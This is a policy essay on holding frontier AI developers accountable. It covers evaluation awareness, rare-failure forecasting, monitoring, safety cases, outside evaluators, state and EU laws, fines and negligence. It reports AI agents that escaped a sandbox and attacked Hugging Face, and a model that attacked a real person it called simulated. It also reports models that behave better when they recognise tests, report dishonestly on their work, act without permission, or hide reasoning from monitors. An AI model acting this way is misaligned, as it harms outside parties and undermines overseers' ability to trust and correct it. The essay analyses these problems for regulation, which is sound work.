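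OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model, describing Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope (OpenAI). Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, according to the model's system card (OpenAI). Both findings could be correct, since a model can behave better in everyday work and worse in unusual situations where it has repeatedly failed. But catastrophes may be more likely to begin in unusual situations, and a developer that chooses its own test can choose a kind on which its model does well. Someone independent therefore has to choose the scenarios, which brings back part of the burden of specifying inputs.

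### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A large test can still miss a dangerous behaviour. If none of 54,000 tasks produced a particular failure, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above 1 in 18,000. A model that performed a million tasks a day could fail about 55 times a day at that rate.

Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate further in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request in a test, they estimate the probability that the model gives a dangerous answer, even if it never gives one in the test. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest tends to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. They fit that pattern in a small sample and extend it to the much larger number of requests the model will receive in use.

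Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. These are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. In the statistical model that Jones and colleagues use, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would have a chance of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 340. A developer could therefore anticipate the risk at that scale without having seen a dangerous answer.

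Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This improves on waiting for failures. But the forecasts are reliable only if future requests resemble those in the sample, and they may not once criminals start looking for weaknesses or customers find a new use for the model. The forecasts also cover only behaviour that the tester has thought to define. AISI designed its September test around past incidents, and it called detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

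### Models that recognise a test

A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI encountered this problem when it investigated the model's behaviour in the July incident. AISI recreated the incident in a simulation and progressively added information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even after 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run.

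The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in these experiments. That could be the result of better training, but its reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to be confident in the results.

If evaluation awareness makes models behave better, it weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. Suppose a test would be as accurate as the audit in the earlier example, except that half of the careless developers' models that should fail recognise the test and behave well. After a pass, the regulator's estimate of the probability that the developer is careful rises to only 60%, rather than 82%, while a failure still lowers it to 20%.

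Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because attacking a simulated target harms nobody. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of Astra's attacks. If so, the 29.2% rate could overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated during the July incident, often for reasons that AISI considers invalid. If a model can make the same mistake in real use, its belief that the victims are imaginary isn't much reassurance. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to recognise a simulation.

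They also found that asking a model about its intentions was a poor substitute for watching what it did. When they asked it separately, Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked when they let it resume the same task. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap. A regulator that relied on such answers could give a dangerous model a good rating.

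Tests can also differ from real use in more ordinary ways. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons the models might do worse against a real company, including that the simulation had no human defenders and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guide could have made the models more dangerous. Because the test measured the models' ability, a regulator should use it to decide how much protection a model needs, not whether its developer has been negligent.

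### Penalties and the incentive to report

Outside testers can produce test results without relying on the developer's honesty, but many precursors are visible only to the developer. Penalising precursors may therefore make developers report fewer of them without making them rarer. If a developer must pay $56 million for each precursor it reports and has a 10% chance of being caught if it conceals one, the penalty for concealment must be at least $560 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must be at least $1.12 billion, which is above the $1 billion ceiling in the earlier example.

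A penalty for concealing incidents also doesn't deter a developer from avoiding looking for them. Anthropic had to search a vast number of transcripts to check for further incidents, and it would have had less reason to do so if each discovery had cost it $56 million. The regulator would then have to require the search, which is a form of input-based accountability.

Aviation encourages people to report near misses by removing most of the blame. In 1974, an airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and reported it to their own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA responded by setting up a reporting scheme, and in 1976 it had NASA take over collecting the reports because pilots were reluctant to report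 their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

NASA removes the names from the reports before it shares them. A pilot who files one within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence for an unintentional violation, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Protecting people who report incidents can produce far more reports. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make reporting aviation incidents compulsory, confidential and, in most cases, free of punishment. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Danish air traffic controllers then filed more than 900 reports in a year, up from about 15 the year before. The law still allowed punishment for failing to report.

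The sixtyfold increase in Danish reports did not reflect an equal increase in danger, so the reports were useful for finding hazards but not for measuring care. NASA similarly warns that its own database depends on who chooses to report and cannot show how common a problem is. No-blame reporting therefore helps an industry learn, but it makes near misses much less useful as a signal in a contract.

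That drawback may be greater for AI. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake may die in the crash, and so has a strong reason to be careful even without a penalty. Most of the harm from an AI developer's mistake can fall on other people. Removing names from reports would also offer little protection, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies and anyone familiar with their models could probably guess which one had filed a report.

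A regulator could keep some of the incentive by waiving the penalty only for precursors that a developer finds itself, reports promptly and fixes, while still penalizing those that a victim or outside tester discovers first. Under this rule, OpenAI would have paid more for the attack on Hugging Face than for an identical attack it had detected and reported itself, which would have given it a financial reason to watch its agents more closely.

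## Which AI safety inputs an outsider can verify

A developer that pays less for incidents it finds itself has a reason to look for them, but an outsider still has to check that it looks properly. Any other safety input a regulator might reward needs the same kind of check. It is usually easy to confirm that a developer has a practice, harder to judge how well the developer carries it out, and harder still to show that the practice makes a catastrophe less likely.

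The entries in this table are rough judgements, because few of these inputs have existed long enough for anyone to measure their effects.

| Input | Evidence it leaves | Who can check it | How easily a developer can do it for show | How fast it dates | Known effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | Scores, transcripts, the version tested | Outside testers who can run the model | Fairly easily, by testing half-heartedly or testing another version | With each model | None unless a bad result changes a decision |
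| Protection of model weights | Access logs, system settings, results of staged break-ins | Security specialists with confidential access | Easily on paper, with difficulty against a staged break-in | Within months, as attackers improve | Good reason to expect less theft, little effect on a model's own misbehaviour |
| Monitoring of agents' actions | Alerts, response times, stored transcripts | Evaluators who can stage misbehaviour | Easily, unless someone stages a test | With each model | Catches some known misbehaviour; effect on hidden misbehaviour unknown |
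| Training practices | Code, training data, reward settings | Evaluators with an employee's access | Easily, by showing only the best-run project | Within months | Plausible, mostly unmeasured |
| Safety staff and computing budgets | Payroll and usage records | Accountants, once someone defines safety work | Easily, by relabelling other work | Slowly | Unknown |
| Recorded release decisions | Dated documents, objections, vetoes | A regulator or evaluator who sees the originals | Easily, by writing the reasons afterwards | Slowly | Depends on whether reviewers ever refuse |
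| Incident response | Timestamps, drill results, reports | Evaluators, and sometimes victims | With difficulty in an unannounced drill | With each change of system | Limits harm that is slow enough to stop |

### Capability tests and model weights

An outsider can check a capability test by running a similar one. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of abilities such as deception and hacking, and gave the testers early versions of the model.

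Until recently, though, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such late testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

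A developer's own tests can miss problems too. OpenAI describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When staff used it under close monitoring, they saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. An auditor could have correctly certified that the model passed the original tests, but the certificate would have been little help in judging whether the model was safe.

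It can also be unclear what a test measures. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly acts against its developer's wishes. AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran such a test and still not know what the result meant.

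Testing reduces risk only if a bad result leads the developer to delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. An auditor should therefore check what the developer promised to do about each possible result, and whether it wrote the promise down before running the test.

The link between protecting a model's weights and preventing harm is clearer, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Specialists can inspect logs and settings, but a staged break-in is better evidence because a well-written security policy alone will not stop it. The specialists cannot publish much of what they find without helping real thieves, so everyone else has to trust their conclusions. Those conclusions go out of date as AI models get better at hacking.

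### Monitoring and training

Monitoring is probably the easiest of these inputs to test thoroughly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face attack. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI later added Control Room, a central switch that can stop any research task within 35 seconds and blocks every request to a model if the switch itself fails, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

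An outsider can test a monitoring system by staging the misbehaviour it is supposed to catch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If an evaluator staged 300 varied attempts and the monitors caught them all, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The test could take as little as a few weeks, but the result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the evaluator thought to stage.

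OpenAI's own test is less convincing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the system after that attack, so it already knew what the monitors had to catch. A real incident in September is better evidence. The monitors took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

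Training practices are much harder to check from outside. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several practices from guidelines OpenAI published in September. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on a task and should track how often models recognise that they are being tested. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work, because the model may otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks innocent.

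To confirm any of this, an evaluator would need the training code and enough time to work out which settings each run used. A developer could also follow the guidelines on the run it shows to evaluators and ignore them on others. OpenAI's recommendation to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them is easier to check, because an auditor can try to alter one.

### Budgets, decisions and incidents

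Safety spending is hard to audit without an agreed definition of safety work, even though it seems like the easiest input to check. In 2024, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety. Former OpenAI safety researcher Jan Leike had claimed that the company was not keeping the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders could not settle the dispute without such a definition and the company's usage records.

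The share of computing power that a developer devotes to safety can depend heavily on what counts as safety. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. If a developer used half of its computing power to run models and then added this monitoring to all of them, the monitoring would take up about 9% of the new total. A developer that counted it would be almost halfway to a 20% target before doing any safety research. The number of safety staff also depends on who is counted, and it does not show whether managers listen to them.

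Records of decisions are more useful because they can show who objected and what happened next. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that several senior managers review the safety argument for a training run and that each be able to veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers in charge should answer for these arguments in their performance reviews. An outsider can easily check the signatures, but it is harder to know whether anyone would use the veto.

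A refusal is therefore stronger evidence than an approval. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the decision but notes that Altman described it as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A careless developer might also hold back a product that its customers would dislike, so the decision would be stronger evidence of care if customers had wanted the model.

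Incident response leaves timestamps, so an evaluator can measure how long staff took to notice a problem and stop it. But the evaluator may not learn of every incident. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some cases only after other people made them public. According to Reuters, the company also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since adopted a framework under which incidents can qualify for disclosure even if they cause no harm, but OpenAI still decides which incidents meet the criteria.

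### Holding a developer to its own argument

A regulator that doesn't know which inputs to require can ask the developer to explain why its system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to industries where failures can be deadly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to justify both building and releasing advanced systems.

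*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September guidelines, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because a new AI model can behave in unexpected ways, which makes it harder to argue that the model is safe than to argue the same for an aircraft or a reactor. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training.

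Apollo's current work at OpenAI gives an idea of what such an argument contains. Apollo is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and escape detection. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that it will examine:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
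- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence. An evaluator would examine training data for the first and stored transcripts for the third. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which claim seems weak.

A regulator can also hold a developer to its safety argument before any harm occurs. If the developer argues that its model is safe because it has no internet access, the argument no longer holds once somebody connects the model. If the developer claims that its monitors miss fewer than 1% of attempted attacks, an evaluator can check by staging attacks. The regulator can then penalise a false or careless claim, even though it never specified which precautions to take.

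A safety case can be much weaker than its separate parts suggest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has made a model subversive, and that the monitors missed 10% of staged misbehaviour. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that the developer has an undetected subversive model, but only if the monitors would miss real subversion at the same rate. A model that really is subversive may hide its reasoning better than a staged example. If the monitors would miss half of such models, the chance is 5%.

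The developer also writes the safety argument, usually because it wants to go ahead. A reviewer has to find any mistaken assumption, like Boeing's about the 737 MAX pilots, even though the developer understands the model better. The Insider reports that every OpenAI research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. An auditor could verify from the system's records that each justification exists, but would have to read the justifications to judge whether they are sound.

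In November, OpenAI proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell when a developer had crossed a threshold and had to demonstrate its safeguards to them.

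### Evaluators inside the companies

Only the developer can see most of the evidence in the table. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but the two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions,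 which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

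Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

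Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a more serious gap for input-based accountability. The assessors may learn a good deal about OpenAI's models and tests, but a regulator would still not know whether staff had paused a run when the rules required it.

Apollo's terms deal with one of these restrictions fairly well. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers can then treat the refusal as evidence, which they could not do if the report left it out.

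Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three staff members in October for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

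Even if outsiders get complete access, there may be too few evaluators to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

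More documents would not have solved that problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports Chiodo's worry that auditors who share an office with staff will befriend them and find it hard to criticise them. This is a drawback of the access that other critics demand. A regulator could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

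Nobody has settled who should pay for this work either. Developers currently choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* improved on earlier arrangements because the several developers it covered had no right to approve it. METR still warned that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability.

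### When compliance proves little

The argument against relying on these inputs is that none of them reliably produces a safe model. A developer could run every test, follow every training guideline, admit every evaluator and still release a dangerous model. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes OpenAI's admission that the industry has not solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor in some respects even though OpenAI had just spent months tightening its procedures. BetterBirth found no measurable health benefit from practices backed by much better evidence than these inputs have.

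The objection is strong against inputs meant to give a model good intentions, but weaker against inputs that limit what a badly behaved model can do. A model with no internet connection cannot attack a hospital over the internet, whatever its intentions, and engineers know a good deal about isolating computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment.

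A regulator can ask for strict isolation during training with some confidence, but customers want models that can use the internet and act on their behalf. OpenAI says that alignment matters more as a model's access grows, so the company comes to depend on alignment methods, the least proven inputs, just as the model reaches the public. This leaves the regulator with much less idea what to ask for at release.

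Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for strong evidence before regulating can leave serious risks neglected, and that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study those risks. Their 15 proposed goals include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A regulator can therefore choose a procedure because it produces evidence, even if nobody knows whether the procedure makes models safer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a similar rationale for SB 53, namely the evidence the law is expected to generate for later policies.

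A requirement can then pay for itself through what the regulator learns. In the earlier example, each extra percentage point of confidence about which safety measure worked was worth $1.8 million a year per developer. A record-keeping requirement that cost $1 million a year would pay for itself if it raised that confidence by a little over half a percentage point.

Evidence about fairly common misbehaviour could accumulate quickly. Suppose evaluators find unauthorised actions in 20 of 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts. The developer then changes how it trains the model, and evaluators find such actions in only five of a second sample of 10,000. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the regulator has evidence about the effect of the training change within weeks. This method requires random samples. OpenAI says that the six incidents it published in September do not indicate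 how often such behaviour occurs, because they are individual cases.

The fall from 20 to five could also mean that the model had become better at hiding its actions. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, and that researchers do not really know how to solve the problem. The samples also would not show directly whether the new practice had reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

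The reply of Casper and colleagues is therefore a good reason to require records, outside access and incident reports now, but it doesn't show that a developer that provides them is safe. The reply also depends on someone acting on the evidence in time, which the FAA failed to do after the first 737 MAX crash. AI regulators may have even less time, because a developer that releases two major models a year could replace a model before anyone has finished analysing its transcripts.

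## How AI laws, liability and insurance combine inputs with outcomes

Lawmakers who want more than records and access have to decide what developers must do, what evidence counts against them and how much they can lose. The American states with laws on advanced AI have largely let developers decide what they must do. These laws require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, which is a form of management-based regulation. The European Union sets some duties directly and can impose far larger fines.

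| Regime | Main duty | What can trigger a sanction | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | A missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
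| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same as New York, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | The same, or a missing audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them, and report serious incidents | An intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to give the Commission information or access | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
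| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | None for developers; the state must set up a system for approving auditors by 2028 | Nothing a developer does | None |
| White House Accord (signed September 2026) | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No formal sanction | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template. New York and Illinois also adopted the computing power and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53. The New York law does not cover companies that only build products on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

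New York's law is easier to update than California's because its amended text creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements (New York State Senate, 2026). This means the office could start with general duties and make some of them more specific later, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

The Illinois audit is the largest addition to the template. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but it could give the state's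 attorney general the evidence to seek one.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on the model's developer. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, as in California, but the Act also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can therefore object to a weak framework even if the developer has followed it fully. A July 2026 amendment postponed separate duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

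The White House Accord is only a page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so the six audits may be hard to compare.

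A company that broke these promises might still face legal consequences. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that announced an outside audit and never commissioned one could be deceiving its customers.

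### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state laws produce less evidence about near misses than their reporting duties suggest. SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The only category that requires no harm is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

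Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights until somebody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer would have to report a similar attack only if its agents had also deceived it in a way that met the law's test. One change to the bill narrowed the reporting requirement to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York and Illinois adopted the same categories of incident. Under the EU's Code, signatories should report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

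These laws require developers to follow their plans because catastrophic harm is too rare to be useful evidence, so it is odd that in most cases they require an incident report only after harm has occurred. Developers could object that if they had to report every near miss, the state would receive too many trivial cases. Requiring reports only for a short list of serious precursors, such as stolen weights and unauthorised access to outside computers, would avoid most of that problem.

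### When a developer loosens its own plan

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it responds if one does, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set minimum standards for these practices. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

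A developer increases its legal exposure by making a specific promise in its framework. Suppose two developers skip the same test before releasing similar models. The one whose framework promised the test can be fined up to $1 million, while the one whose framework never mentioned it has broken no promise. A cautious lawyer would advise both to write as little as the law allows. The Illinois auditor may not correct this, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its framework, not whether the framework is good.

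A developer can also change the promises in its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval and can make the change before explaining it. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until a certain safeguard works, and waiting would cost it $300 million. It could amend the framework at almost no cost instead of breaking the promise and risking a penalty of up to $1 million.

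Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary commitment for handling dangerous AI abilities, is a prominent example of such a change. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version instead relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

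California's SB 53 was already in force, but it did little to discourage the change. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with the law, so the pause pledge was a voluntary promise outside that framework. Even if the framework had included the pledge, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and justify the change.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers make such changes. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, the least careful companies may determine how fast AI develops, and the pause may not make anyone safer. A developer that could never drop a promise might also have to keep paying for a measure that new technology had made useless, and it would promise much less in the first place.

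But a promise is of little use if the developer can withdraw it as soon as it becomes expensive. A law could require the developer to publish a proposed change to its framework 90 days before it takes effect, and to apply the old framework to any model already in training. The developer then couldn't escape a promise about a particular model by rewriting the framework shortly before release. If the change would drop a useless measure that costs $50 million a year, the delay would waste about $12 million.

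### Fines and the cost of care

The maximum fines in the state laws are very small compared with the cost of the care they may be meant to secure. In the running example, care costs $50 million a year. If California caught every breach and always imposed its maximum fine of $1 million, a developer that broke one promise and avoided that cost would still be $49 million better off. The fines would match the saving only if the developer committed 50 violations in a year. In New York or Illinois, where the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation, it would take 18 violations.

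Enforcement will not be that reliable. If the auditor from the earlier examples fails 80% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones, a $1 million fine means that being careful lowers a developer's expected fine by only $700,000. The $50 million figure is invented, but some real precautions probably cost more. If a developer spent $1 billion a year on running its models, and monitoring like OpenAI's added 20% to that, it would cost $200 million a year, which is 200 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

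California and New York both considered higher fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. New York cut its fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. With the same auditor, the original New York fines would have given incentives of $7 million and $21 million, which are still too small to motivate the care in the example but large enough to motivate many cheaper precautions.

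The EU's maximum fine is much higher. A company with $20 billion of turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which would give it a $420 million incentive to take care with the same auditor. Any company with turnover above about $2.4 billion could face a fine large enough to make the $50 million of care worthwhile. However, the Commission may impose much less than the maximum, and a developer's incentive depends on the fine it expects.

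Small fines may be adequate for the cheaper duties, since publishing a framework, sending a summary of a risk assessment or reporting an incident probably costs a large company less than $700,000. The state laws are therefore better suited to producing information than to inducing expensive precautions, which fits the evidence-gathering purpose that *Trust but Verify* gives them. Developers also have reasons outside the statutes to keep their promises, such as their standing with customers and staff. But a $1 million fine can't be relied on to stop a developer from releasing a model early.

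### Negligence

The state laws also leave in place existing rights to sue a developer after an accident. The New York and Illinois laws do not create a new right for victims to sue over a breach of the statute itself. The usual claim would be negligence. In California, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

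Negligence combines an outcome (harm) with an input (the defendant's conduct). Nobody can bring a claim until harm has occurred, and the court then decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A defendant is negligent if

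*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Strictly, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. In the example with a $20 billion catastrophe, the right measure costs $50 million and prevents $180 million of harm a year on average, so a developer that knew this and skipped the measure would be negligent.

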